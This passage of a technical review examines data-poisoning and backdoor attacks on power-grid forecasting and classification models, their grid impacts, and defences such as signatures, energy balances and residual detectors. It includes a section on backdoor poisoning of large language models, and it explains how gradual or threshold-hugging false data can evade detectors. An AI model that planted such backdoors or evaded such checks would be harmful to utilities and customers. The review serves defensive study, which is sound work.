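
Most attackers would therefore start with a rough guess and improve it. They choose some false data, train a copy of the model with it, work out which small changes to the false data would increase W, make those changes and train again. This is called gradient ascent. Working out the changes is the difficult step, because the false data affect W only through the parameters that training produces. For simple models such as linear regression, the slope of the training loss is zero at the best fit, and it must still be zero at the new best fit after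 a false reading changes slightly. The attacker can therefore calculate how the parameters will shift by solving a set of linear equations. Neural networks generally require approximations.

Gradient ascent can stop at an attack that no small change improves, even though a very different attack would do more damage. Finding the most damaging attack and proving that none is worse remains very hard. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues studied attacks on ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large parameters, using both numerical and categorical inputs. A commercial solver could find the most damaging attack only for toy cases with one false sample and at most two inputs of each type.

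In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tried to find the best attacks on a simple classifier using eight public datasets. None of their 128 one-hour runs could prove that it had found the best attack. With their better formulation, the best possible attack could be at most 4% stronger than the best one they had found in some cases, and up to 78% stronger in others.

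Good attacks were much easier to find. On seven of the eight datasets, a local search with five separate starts took less than a second on average. The damage varied widely between datasets. With 5% of the data poisoned, the classifier's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset but by 1.4 points on a breast-cancer dataset. Costa and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but did not test them, so a defender can't yet predict from a dataset's general properties how vulnerable its model will be.

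The difficulty of finding the best attack therefore offers little protection. It also means that the same number of false readings might do more damage than a published experiment shows.

In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on four kinds of linear regression, using health, loan and house-price data and poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. In the worst case, the mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. The health model predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and 20% poisoning changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139% in one type of regression. The strongest attacks took between two and seven minutes on the loan and house-price data. A cruder attack took a tenth of a second or less and was usually somewhat weaker. It needed only the averages and correlations in the data and some of the model's predictions, and it placed false points near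 the edges of the permitted range, where leverage tends to be high.

Most of these attacks also worked about as well when the attacker prepared them on similar data instead of the actual training set. Keeping the gateway's history secret would therefore not stop someone who has load data from a similar neighbourhood.

Later methods have improved on these attacks. In *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (2026), Guedes-Ayala and colleagues solve the two linked problems together and report that this beat gradient ascent in almost all cases. Their own method for choosing numerical inputs increased the error by up to another 8%.

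### Moving the attack to a stream of readings

All of these attacks are designed for a fixed training set, which an online learner doesn't have. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues adapted the regression attack to a stream of readings and ran it on the small embedded board described earlier.

The attack targets a linear model that predicts a gas-fired power plant's output from hourly records of temperature, air pressure, humidity and the vacuum in the turbine's exhaust. It reads the records in memory, selects some, shifts their features in the direction that increases the model's error, and feeds them back into the stream. It repeats this on each new batch, so one long attack becomes a series of short ones.

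Running the attack in ten rounds of about 957 records each took 17.37 seconds in total, about half the 34.71 seconds needed to attack all 9,568 records at once, and produced the same error. Smaller batches save time because the attack's running time grows faster than the amount of data. In a separate test at a 20% poisoning rate, an 8.5-fold increase in data, from 1,125 records to 9,568, made the attack take almost 18 times as long.

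The researchers also changed the attack to start with the records that the current model fits worst, instead of picking records at random. Squared error gives more weight to large residuals, so a record that is already far from the line has more influence on the parameters, and a small change to it has more effect. This is a better explanation than the one given in the paper, which is that such points usually lie on the decision boundary. A decision boundary separates categories, and a regression model doesn't have one.

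A second version of the attack saves more time because it moves a whole run of consecutive records at once and so needs far fewer retrainings. Zhu and colleagues compared both versions with the 2018 method of Jagielski and colleagues on 1,125 records. The model's mean squared error on clean data was 0.0035 before any attack.

| | 2018 method | 2023, one record at a time | 2023, consecutive records |
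|---|---|---|---|
| Error at 5% poisoning | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Error at 10% | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Error at 15% | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Error at 20% | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Seconds at 20% | 1.94 | 1.91 | 0.61 |

Selecting the worst-fitting records made the attack somewhat stronger. Moving them together made it about three times as fast but less than half as damaging. This weaker version may be closer to a real attack at a gateway, where an attacker who falsifies a day's totals alters 96 consecutive readings and can't pick the most influential ones from the whole week.

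At the larger sample sizes tested, 20% poisoning raised the mean squared error from about 0.0037 to about 0.04. The plant's output is scaled from 0 to 1, so the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) rose from about 6% of the output range to about 20%.

Low poisoning rates also did considerable damage. In the one-record-at-a-time version, 5% poisoning caused almost a third of the extra error that 20% did, so a utility that limited an attacker to 5% instead of 20% would prevent only about two-thirds of the extra error.

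### How much the 2023 study shows

The study shows that poisoning an online regression model takes very little computing power, but I wouldn't conclude much from the time saved.

Even the slower attack finished in 35 seconds, while the gateway in the earlier example retrains once a night. An intruder could also prepare the false readings on a faster computer elsewhere. Speed matters more for instruments such as phasor measurement units, which report many times a second.

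The reported damage depends on several assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacker can alter any feature or label in the stream, up to the chosen poisoning rate. Each new batch completely replaces the previous one, so no older clean data remain to dilute the false records. The gateway's one-week window, however, still holds six days of clean data after one day of false data.

The values in the false records also only have to stay between 0 and 1, so a record can combine a temperature, pressure and humidity that couldn't occur together. Zhu and colleagues assume that no anomaly detector catches the false records, and they didn't test any defence. A simple check for impossible weather might have removed some false records, but the experiment can't show how many.

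The data are also limited to a single plant between 2006 and 2011. They describe how its output depends on operating conditions, a steadier relationship than a neighbourhood's demand. Jagielski and colleagues found that their attacks increased the error less on data that a linear model already fitted badly. A noisy load forecaster might therefore show a smaller relative increase in error than the plant model, although its forecasts would be worse to begin with.

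Zhu and colleagues left neural networks for future work. The 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues drops the assumption that the attacker knows the type of model. The 2023 figures are best treated as evidence of what a well-placed attacker can do to an undefended linear model, and a utility can't use them to estimate its own losses.

### Does the share matter, or the count?

Research on language models seems to contradict the emphasis on poisoning rates. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave them a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter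 model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The eight-point example behaves very differently. Suppose that the two false readings at (1, 0) stay the same while the honest data grow, with each honest reading repeated 10 or 100 times:

| Honest readings | False readings | Poisoning rate | Resulting w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 20% | 0.505 |
| 80 | 2 | 2.4% | 0.911 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.990 |

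The share of false readings matters here because honest and false readings affect the same parameter. A backdoor may use a parameter that the honest readings barely affect. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single false sample can be enough to put a backdoor in a linear regression model. The clearest case is an input that never varies in the honest data. Those data contain no information about how the model should respond when that input changes, so one false sample has extreme leverage and can determine the response, however many honest samples there are.

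The proof shows how a backdoor can depend on the number of poisoned samples while ordinary forecasting errors depend on their share of the training data. It covers only simple models, though, and doesn't explain why a backdoor in a language model takes about 250 samples. It also leaves open whether a utility would notice the false sample.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies overall accuracy instead of backdoors. It proves that if the training loss is smooth and has a clear best fit, a small poisoning rate shifts the parameters roughly in proportion to that rate. The added error on clean data generally grows with the square of the rate. In the example, raising the share of readings at (1, 0) from 1% to 2% almost doubles the shift in w, from 0.038 to 0.074, and makes the added error 3.8 times as large.

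The square rule applies only to small poisoning rates. In the power-plant experiment, the error rose roughly in a straight line between poisoning rates of 5% and 20%. The language models that Halder and colleagues trained didn't follow the rule either, although their overall quality worsened as the poisoned share grew.

For a gateway with a one-week window, the share of poisoned readings is a more useful measure of ordinary forecasting errors than their number. The window always holds 672 readings, so one false day makes up 14% of it. A language model's training set can grow, so the same 250 documents can become an ever smaller share. Defenders can't rely on a low share in the same way when they are concerned about a backdoor in a grid forecast.

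Even for ordinary errors, the falsified share of the whole window can be misleading. Suppose the gateway's model has separate parameters for the evening peak, from 5 p.m. to 8 p.m. The window contains 84 readings from those hours. Someone who falsifies the peak readings on two evenings alters only 24 readings, which is 3.6% of the window but 29% of the readings that determine the evening forecast. The same problem arises with rare conditions. If the week included only one very hot afternoon, a few false readings from it could largely determine the model's forecast for the next one.

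## From a wrong model to a wrong grid decision

A poisoned forecast causes harm through the decisions that people and programs base on it. The same error can overload a transformer, waste a little money or change nothing, depending on how close the grid is to its limits at that hour.

### Following one bad forecast down the street

Suppose the transformer in the gateway's neighbourhood can carry 140 kilowatts, and the load between 5 p.m. and 8 p.m. will be 160 kilowatts. The street's battery has to supply the other 20 kilowatts for three hours, or 60 kilowatt-hours. Each afternoon the utility charges the battery with the amount of energy it will need according to the forecast.

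| Forecast for the evening | Energy stored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (160 kW) | 60 kWh | The battery covers the whole evening |
| 10% too low (144 kW) | 12 kWh | The battery is empty after 36 minutes, and the transformer then runs 14% above its limit for 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 10% too high (176 kW) | 108 kWh | The battery still holds 48 kWh at 8 p.m. |

Both errors are the same size, but only the low forecast puts the transformer at risk. A forecast that is 10% too low leaves the battery with 80% less energy than the street needs. At 12.5% too low, the forecast falls to 140 kilowatts and the battery gets no charge, so a larger error does no further damage. If the transformer could carry 200 kilowatts, none of these errors would overload it.

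Several things could still prevent an outage. Most transformers can run somewhat above their limit for a few hours, although this makes them age faster, especially in hot weather. An operator who sees the load pass 140 kilowatts might be able to slow down electric-car charging. The utility could also set a minimum charge of, say, 40 kilowatt-hours that no forecast can lower, which would shorten the overload to one hour. If none of this is enough, a fuse or protective relay disconnects the street to save the transformer, and 200 homes lose power.

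A utility can run the same test on a real model by replaying past days. It shifts the forecast up and down at different hours, reruns the program that makes the decision, and records the extra cost, the overloads, the voltages outside their limits and the energy it could not supply. Repeating the test with one safeguard removed at a time shows how much the utility depends on each.

The usual measures of forecast error don't show how an error affects grid decisions. Mean squared error, for example, penalizes a forecast that is 16 kilowatts too low as much as one that is 16 kilowatts too high, and counts an error at 3 a.m. as much as one at 6 p.m. *Risk-Aware Objective-Based Forecasting in Inertia Management* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mismatch in large grids, where forecasters minimize statistical error but the programs that use their forecasts minimize cost or maximize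 reliability. Current practice assumes that forecasts with low statistical error lead to good decisions.

### Load forecasting: large errors and obvious ones

Few researchers have studied what a poisoned model does to a grid. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, reviewed attacks on learned models in power systems and found much less work on poisoning than on evasion. They attributed the gap to an assumption that training is secure. They also found that fewer of the poisoning papers proposed a defence.

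Liang, He and Chen (2019) ran one of the earliest poisoning experiments on a grid model in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*. They used data from a 2012 load-forecasting competition and attacked two forecasters, a linear regression and a neural network, while an outlier detector screened the training data. For the regression, they derived a formula that estimates the new model after each round of poisoning without retraining it. They then used the regression attack to build one for the neural network. According to Agah and colleagues, the attack worked whether it altered the load readings, the temperatures or both.

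An attacker can get past an outlier detector that uses a fixed threshold by keeping every false reading just inside it, and can still push all the readings in the same direction. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes a 2014 competition entry that screened its data with such a threshold.

The 2023 review by Zhang and colleagues describes a load-forecasting attack that raised the average error from 5.22% to more than 70%. The review cites an unrelated mathematics paper for this figure, but its description of the attack matches the method and data of Liang and colleagues, so the figure is probably theirs. The review doesn't give the poisoning rate. It also describes a 2018 experiment by Luo and colleagues, who multiplied load readings by random errors. Changing 30% of the readings by more than 40% raised the average error from 5.22% to about 10%. Carefully chosen false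 data therefore seem to do far more damage than random errors.

However, an average error of 70% would be hard to miss. If control room engineers expected 30 gigawatts of demand and the model forecast 9, they would reject the forecast and use another one. To affect a decision, an attacker needs to keep the error small enough that the engineers still believe the forecast.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, used an evasion attack to trace how such errors affect the power supply. The grid operator uses the load forecast to decide which power plants to start and how much each should generate. If the forecast is too low, the operator may start too few plants, and plants that start slowly can't make up the difference in time. The operator may then have to shed load, or cut off some customers to keep the rest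 of the grid running. In simulations on a test network with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), the attack caused load shedding with high probability. On a network with 118 buses, false data in a limited area had effects across the whole system.

A poisoned forecaster that made the same errors would lead to the same decisions. But if it forecasts too low every evening, operators can notice the pattern and correct for it within days. An attacker can avoid this with a backdoor, which produces the error only on a chosen day.

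### Inertia forecasting: a small error that costs money

Grid operators also need to know how much inertia their system will have. Large generators spin in step with the grid, and the energy in their rotation slows the fall in frequency when a power plant suddenly fails. Most solar farms and batteries have no spinning mass, so operators increasingly forecast inertia and pay for more when they expect too little. They pay for inertia they don't need if the forecast is too low, and if it is too high, the frequency will fall faster than they planned for when a plant fails.

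*Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to raise the operator's costs. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker looks for false data that raise the cost of running the grid as much as possible while keeping the forecast error small, because a large error might set off a consistency check. The poisoning version of the attack changes some of the model's inputs, such as forecasts of generation and load, but not the recorded inertia values the model learns to predict, so checking those values would not reveal the attack.

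With 5% changes to the inputs, the forecast's average percentage error was only 2–3% larger than normal. A utility that monitored only this error would probably attribute the difference to ordinary variation. However, Chen and colleagues, whose 2026 attack on forecasts of small energy resources is described earlier, note that the inertia attack poisoned a random 50% of the training samples and targeted a linear regression. Few attackers could alter half of a large archive, even if each change were small. A gateway with a one-week window would be easier to poison, because three and a half days of false readings would fill half the window.

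### GridTroj: three operating jobs on small networks

The 2026 attack GridTroj also targets the decision rather than the forecast error. It plants a backdoor in a model that forecasts solar, wind and other local resources, causing the model to produce forecasts chosen to disrupt the operating plan.

Chen and colleagues tested it on three jobs. The first was voltage control, which is meant to reduce the energy lost in the wires and keep voltages within limits. The second was economic dispatch, which schedules batteries and electricity purchases at the lowest cost. The third combined both and added electric-car charging. The tests used four standard networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses, with 200 scenarios for each job on each network. In every scenario, a program made a plan from the forecast, and the researchers applied that plan to what happened. They compared the result with that of the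 best plan the program could have made with a perfect forecast.

| Job (average of four networks) | Gap from the best plan, clean model | Gap under attack | Voltage violations, clean model | Violations under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.873 | 0.124% | 0.795% |
| Economic dispatch | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.066% | 0.278% |
| Combined job | 0.031 | 0.278 | 0.142% | 0.483% |

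A gap of 0.110 means the result was 11% worse than the best plan. A violation is a voltage below 95% or above 105% of its normal value. In voltage control, the attack made the gap about eight times as large and violations more than six times as common.

These large increases start from small numbers. The 87% gap in voltage control applies to line losses and voltage penalties, which are a small part of the cost of supplying electricity. If a network loses 3% of its energy in its wires, an 87% increase would raise that to 5.6%. More than 99% of voltages also stayed within their limits. The effect on the 123-bus network was smaller than average, with a gap of 0.454 and violations of 0.322%, so the figures may not apply to a real distribution network with thousands of connection points.

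GridTroj also shows why forecast error is a poor measure of damage. For the same change in the forecast, it did about twice as much damage in voltage control as BackTime, an earlier backdoor method that targets only the forecast, because of the timing and direction of the errors. Forecasts that were too high did more damage than forecasts that were too low, the reverse of the street example, because these models forecast local generation instead of demand. Beyond a certain size, larger errors did no further damage.

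The attack was also difficult to detect. When the attacker's pattern was absent, the poisoned model's mean squared error on the 33-bus network was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for a clean model. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data scored 0.504 and 0.505 at telling poisoned data from honest data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same detectors scored 0.660 and 0.728 against BackTime. Simple physical checks could catch some of the older attacks, which sometimes produced solar output at night, but they flagged almost nothing in GridTroj's data.

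For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the earlier inertia method on the same tasks, and its average gap in voltage control was 0.335. Some of this gap probably comes from the model, because the inertia method used a linear regression whose error on clean data was more than twice that of the modern forecaster (0.114 compared with 0.046 on the 33-bus network). Without results for an unpoisoned linear regression, we cannot tell how much of the gap the poisoning caused.

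One day on the 33-bus network shows how the damage happened. The poisoned model forecast too much solar power, so the program didn't charge the batteries enough beforehand. In the evening, the network ran short and the utility had to buy power at peak prices, while the program cut back or interrupted electric-car charging. The settings of the transformers and capacitor banks that control voltage didn't change. If the utility could slow the chargers at short notice, the attack only cost money and inconvenienced drivers, but otherwise the program found no plan that kept the network within its limits.

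The second outcome, in which the program finds no acceptable plan, is a serious warning but not a simulated outage. Chen and colleagues interpret it as a severe security failure, but in practice a utility might accept a low voltage for an hour or connect to a neighbouring feeder (a line that carries power out to customers). The study also fixed the charging plan and the main switching decisions a day ahead, and included no operator who could change them when solar output fell short. The attacker needs access twice, first to poison the training data and later to put the pattern into live readings.

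### Misreading a disturbance

A poisoned classifier does harm in a different way, by sending people to the wrong place or missing an event. *Poisoning Attack against Event Classification in Distribution Synchrophasor Measurements* (Kamal, Shahsavari and Mohsenian-Rad, 2021) describes an attack on a model that compares measurements from two points on a feeder to determine whether a disturbance began on that feeder or elsewhere in the grid. If the model attributes a local fault to the wider grid, failing equipment may stay in service longer. If it makes the opposite mistake, a crew may waste hours inspecting a healthy line.

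The experiment used measurements of real events, and the attacker knew everything about the model. In the main example, 40 of the 250 training events were false, a poisoning rate of 16%. The researchers also tested rates from 10% to 30%. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, the attack reduced accuracy by more than 20%. A model with a straight boundary between the two categories was more robust to the poisoning than one with a curved boundary, although the curved one was better without an attack.

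*Feature Collusion Attack on PMU Data-driven Event Classification*, a later study by Ghasemkhani, Haridas and colleagues, used a much larger set of real data, recorded in 2016 and 2017 by 23 phasor measurement units in the western United States. The model classified events as frequency disturbances, line outages or transformer outages. The attacker could read the measurements and event logs but didn't know how the model worked. To make each false example, the attacker slightly altered a recording of one type of event so that it resembled another type to the model, but kept its original label.

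| False events added to 5,486 honest ones | Poisoning rate | Accuracy of the main model | Accuracy of a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92.87% | 75.23% |
| 500 | 8% | 61.90% to 84.14% | 35.60% to 64.44% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 50.89% to 72.74% | 24.21% to 55.47% |

The ranges cover six combinations of event types. In the worst case, the neural network did worse than expected from random guessing among the three types. The utility would notice a drop this large if it tested the model on events it knew to be clean, but might not if the test events came from the same poisoned archive.

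A backdoor can go unnoticed when a model is tested on clean data. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a fault detector on simulated high and low voltages in a 123-bus network. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean data was 0.84, against 0.87 for a clean model, a difference that a utility could mistake for normal variation between training runs. When the attacker's pattern was present, the model tended to report a real fault as normal operation. The attack worked with 10% of the training data poisoned and became more effective as that share rose to 40%, the highest tested.

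This experiment gave the attacker considerable advantages, including a partial role in training the model. It also measured only how the model labelled the data. A missed fault matters most when nothing else would detect it. On most grids, protective relays measure current or voltage themselves and open a breaker according to fixed settings. They would still respond to a serious short circuit, but they might not respond to the slower voltage problems simulated here. A utility that replaced those fixed settings with a learned detector would lose this safeguard.

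### Learning the wrong price

Poisoning can also affect a model that sets prices. Agah and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Gunn and colleagues on a program that used reinforcement learning to price electricity for profit. The program tried different prices, observed how much it earned and moved toward the prices that seemed to earn more. The attacker altered the record of these trials to reverse the program's estimate of which way to move prices. For example, if raising the evening price had increased profit, the altered record could make it appear to have reduced profit.

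Depending on the attack, the program stopped improving, lost money or increased peak demand. The increase in peak demand matters most for the grid. If the price fell at 6 p.m. on the street described earlier, customers might use more electricity when the transformer was already at its limit. A utility could reduce the damage by setting a minimum evening price, and customers on fixed tariffs wouldn't respond to the price change.

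Related work since then has looked at evasion. In another 2022 experiment, listed by Zhang and colleagues, several smart buildings learned to adjust their demand together, and one that turned malicious made the group's total demand rise and fall more sharply, by 41.43% on the researchers' measure. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) studies false inputs to models that forecast electricity prices. Poisoning could produce similar errors in such models, but these evasion attacks don't show how much training data an attacker would need to alter.

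### Could poisoning cause a blackout?

Ghasemkhani and colleagues warn that a compromised classifier could lead to extended blackouts, and Jean and Kuniyilh warn of catastrophic physical consequences, but both teams measured only how well a model classified events. Agah and colleagues overstate the risk in the power-plant experiment by Zhu and colleagues when they argue that an incorrect estimate of the plant's output would make it impossible to balance supply and demand correctly. Every forecast is somewhat incorrect, and operators hold reserve for that reason.

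Among these studies, the strongest evidence of lost supply is the load shedding in a 2019 simulation of an evasion attack on a 14-bus network. The closest result in the poisoning experiments is GridTroj's failure to find an acceptable plan. The other measured harms were higher costs, more voltage violations, worse forecasts and more misclassified events.

The effect of a forecast error depends on its size relative to the reserve. If someone poisoned the models on 5,000 gateways like the one above, and each forecast was 16 kilowatts too low, together they would miss 80 megawatts of demand. That is about a third of the average error of Great Britain's best national solar forecast, so a grid of that size already copes with larger errors. But national reserve can't help an overloaded transformer on one street. If poisoned edge models do cut off customers, the result would most likely be small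 outages on hot or cold evenings, which a utility could easily blame on the weather.

To cause a wide blackout, the wrong forecast would have to affect a large part of the grid, come when reserves were already low, and go uncorrected until it was too late to start more generation. A backdoor makes the timing easier because the attacker can wait for a day when reserves are low. An inertia forecast that is too high is especially worrying because nothing seems wrong until a large power plant fails. The frequency could then fall so fast that automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers. The inertia attack described above was designed to raise costs, so its results can't show how likely this is. A better test would simulate the sudden loss of a large plant on a grid whose operator had bought too little inertia because of a poisoned forecast.

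## Checking readings before they are used for training

A utility can screen its readings for signs of tampering before a model is trained on them. Some checks apply to one reading at a time and need almost no computing power. Others need extra meters or a second model that forecasts each reading. The table lists five checks, roughly in order of how much equipment and computing power they need.

| Check | What it catches | What passes | Where it can run |
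|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and time stamp | Readings that someone altered, invented or replayed on the way | False readings that the meter itself signed | Edge node |
| Physical range | Impossible values and broken meters | Any plausible value | Edge node |
| Energy balance | Household readings that don't add up to the feeder's reading | Changes that cancel out or resemble ordinary losses | Edge node, if it also receives the feeder's reading |
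| Comparison with neighbours | One home or street that departs from similar ones | The same change made to many at once | Edge node for homes, control centre for streets |
| Forecast residual | Sudden changes | Slow changes | Edge node, if the model is small |

### Signatures and time stamps

A digital signature is a code that a meter computes from a reading and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading came from that meter and that nobody has changed it since. If the meter also signs the time and a running count, an attacker can't pass off old readings as new ones, and removing readings leaves a gap in the count.

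The FBI's *AI Data Security*, a joint information sheet from May 2025, recommends using signatures, storing data securely and tracking provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. The NSA adds that signatures can authenticate trusted revisions of a dataset, which would cover changes made by a program that fills in missing readings. For data from outside suppliers, such as a weather feed, the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarizes the advice as checking provenance, authenticating the source and making vendors verify their data.

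The neighbourhood gateway described earlier complicates this, because it trains on the total for 200 homes and the meters sign only their own readings. To check a total later, the utility has to keep the signed readings that make it up. One week's window contains 134,400 of them, or about 11 megabytes at 80 bytes each. A small board can verify a signature in a few milliseconds, so checking 200 readings takes about a second every 15 minutes. The utility should verify the stored readings again just before training, preferably on another computer, in case an intruder at the gateway has changed them.

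A signature can't show that a reading is true. If a customer runs a wire around the meter, the meter measures too little electricity and signs the result.

Time stamps need a separate check, because a clock that is two hours slow moves the 6 p.m. peak to 4 p.m. in the training data even when every value is correct. Draft meter-data rules from the CPUC, California's utility regulator, include a test for clock drift in meters and in the devices that read them.

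### Ranges, totals and neighbours

A home with a 100-amp connection at 230 volts can't draw much more than 23 kilowatts for long, so a 15-minute reading well above 5.75 kilowatt-hours is probably wrong. Utilities already run checks like this on billing data. The CPUC rules include checks for sudden spikes and for unusually high or low use, which can reveal a faulty meter or stolen electricity.

Many meters also keep a running total. Oracle's *Configuring VEE Rules*, the manual for widely sold utility software, describes a rule that compares this total with the sum of the interval readings. If an attacker changes the 15-minute interval readings but not the running total, the data will fail the check. The software also raises an alert when it has estimated a device's readings for a long time, which helps keep a model from learning mainly from estimates.

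None of these rules will catch a customer who uses two kilowatts and reports one, but the energy balance at the transformer, described earlier, might. In that example, ten customers who reported half their use left a gap of 2.5 kilowatts, too small to stand out in a single reading. A training check can average the gap over a day's 96 readings. If the gap normally varies by about two kilowatts from one reading to the next, and the variations are independent, the daily average varies by only 0.2 kilowatts. A steady 2.5-kilowatt gap would then be obvious, provided the utility knows what the losses should be. If the theft began before the utility measured its normal losses, its figure for those losses already includes the theft.

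The balance doesn't identify which home is responsible, and it misses changes that cancel out. If one home reports a kilowatt too much and another a kilowatt too little, the total is still correct. This does no harm to a model that forecasts the total, but it could mislead a theft detector that learns from individual homes.

Comparing each home with its neighbours can narrow the search for false readings. The CPUC rules include a separate high-and-low check that uses the previous day's consumption of similar customers in the same area, because residential use changes a lot with the weather and a customer's own history can be a poor guide. The neighbours' median is a safer comparison than their average, because a few false readings can't move it far. But if an intruder at the gateway lowers all 200 homes by 10%, each home still matches its neighbours, and only a comparison with other streets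 or with the transformer would reveal the change.

### Forecasting the next reading at the edge

Chen, Hayawi and colleagues (2022) designed a detector that forecasts the next set of readings and checks how far the real ones differ from the forecast (*Vector Auto-Regression-Based False Data Injection Attack Detection Method in Edge Computing Environment*). They built it to catch false live data, not to protect a training set.

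Auto-regression forecasts a quantity from its own recent values. Vector auto-regression forecasts several quantities together, using the recent values of all of them. Suppose two neighbouring feeders, A and B, carry 100 and 120 kilowatts, and past data show that A's next reading is usually 0.7 times A's last reading plus 0.3 times B's. The forecast for A is then 106 kilowatts. If the meter reports 90, the residual (the difference between the reading and the forecast) is 16 kilowatts. If the forecast is normally off by about 4, that residual is four times its usual size and would set off an alarm with a threshold of three times the usual size.

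The 2022 detector does this for a whole network:

1. It takes the last 120 estimates of the network's voltage angles and fits a matrix T that relates each angle to all the angles one step earlier.
2. It multiplies the latest angles θ̂ by T to forecast the next ones: θ̃ = Tθ̂.
3. It converts these into forecast power readings, P̃ = Hθ̃, where H is the same matrix that state estimation uses.
4. When the real readings P arrive, it divides each difference P̃ − P by the error expected for that meter, which combines meter noise with uncertainty in the forecast.
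5. It raises an alarm if the largest of these scaled differences exceeds a threshold, or if the ordinary state-estimation residual exceeds its own threshold.
6. It replaces the flagged readings with the forecasts and repeats the state estimation.

The second threshold keeps the old protection against broken meters. Using the largest difference in step 5, rather than the sum of the differences, helps detect attacks that change only a few readings.

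Chen and colleagues tested the detector on a simulated 14-bus network with 1% meter noise. The attacker knew the network's layout and falsified readings for 20 minutes without changing the ordinary residual, so detection depended on the forecast. The detector caught 95% of the false data at a 5% false-alarm rate and more than 87% at lower rates. Its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.36, compared with 1.59 for plain auto-regression, because the angles in a network move together.

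The vector model had 169 coefficients to fit and the plain one had 13, so the vector model detected fewer attacks when the window was short. Detection also got worse when the window was too long, and the researchers settled on a window of 120 samples.

A small board can easily fit 169 coefficients, but the study was a computer simulation and gave no running times on edge hardware. The detector also needs readings from the whole network, which one gateway wouldn't have. A gateway could use a simpler version that forecasts its total from recent totals and temperatures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this version would flag about five untampered totals a day.

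### What has improved since 2022

Some newer work makes it easier to run detectors near the equipment. *FDIFormer* (2026) describes a detector that copies the messages that protection devices exchange on a substation's network, so it adds no delay to the protection system. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) proposes running residual checks on a gateway or substation computer inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor. An intruder who controls the rest of the gateway's software would find it harder to switch off the check, but could still feed it false readings.

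Network monitoring alone is a weak defence against altered values. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that used only header information from real control messages, such as their type and timing. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, but only 11% of those that changed a value, because the value isn't in the header.

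The same study found a serious weakness in forecast residuals. If an attacker changes the readings gradually, each forecast starts from slightly false data, so the next residual stays small. Hoque and colleagues compared a forecast test with a distance test, which learns the few patterns in which a grid's voltages and angles normally change together. On the 14-bus network, six patterns described the normal behaviour of 27 quantities. The test measures how far a new estimate lies from anything those patterns can produce, and that distance does not depend on how slowly the attacker changed the readings.

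| Change in one angle per step | Forecast test, 14 buses | Distance test, 14 buses | Forecast test, 118 buses | Distance test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

Each figure is the share of 50 simulated attacks that the test detected. The researchers aimed for false alarms on 5% of honest sequences, and the distance test's rate on the larger network was lower, at 1.1%. But it also detected fewer attacks there, which is a concern because real grids have more than 118 buses. Combining the two tests didn't help with the slowest attack, where detection was 40%. An attacker can also stay close to the normal patterns by changing many readings together, though this is hard to do while moving one chosen angle. On average, 88% of the energy of a change to one angle falls outside those patterns.

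### Guarding a training set instead of a control room

Slow changes matter more for training data than for live data, because an attacker poisoning a model can build up an error gradually, while one trying to mislead an operator tonight needs a large error immediately. Suppose that a gateway forecasts each total from the previous one plus the usual change for that time of day. If an attacker increases the false amount by 0.03 kilowatts at every reading, the total is 20 kilowatts too high after a week, but no single residual has grown by more than 0.03 kilowatts. Comparing the week's totals with the transformer meter's readings, or with forecasts from a model that stopped learning before the week began, would reveal the full 20 kilowatts.

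A constant error can also largely disappear from the residuals after the first false reading. If someone adds 20 kilowatts to feeder A in the earlier example, the first residual rises by 20 kilowatts. The next forecast starts from that false reading and is 14 kilowatts too high, so the second residual rises by only 6. Chen and colleagues avoid this by replacing flagged readings with forecasts, but that works only if the detector catches the first false reading.

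In return, the defender gets more time. A live detector has to judge a reading before the operator acts on it, while a gateway that retrains at night can wait until the evening and check what happened before and after a suspicious reading. It can also average small errors over a day, as with the energy balance.

The two jobs also need different measures of success. Chen and colleagues counted how many false readings they caught. A check on training data should be judged by how far the missed readings move the model, because a few with high leverage can do more damage than many ordinary ones. The 2022 results don't show this effect, because the researchers never trained a forecaster on the readings they missed. The attack also lasted only twenty minutes, which would affect one or two of the 672 totals in the gateway's window.

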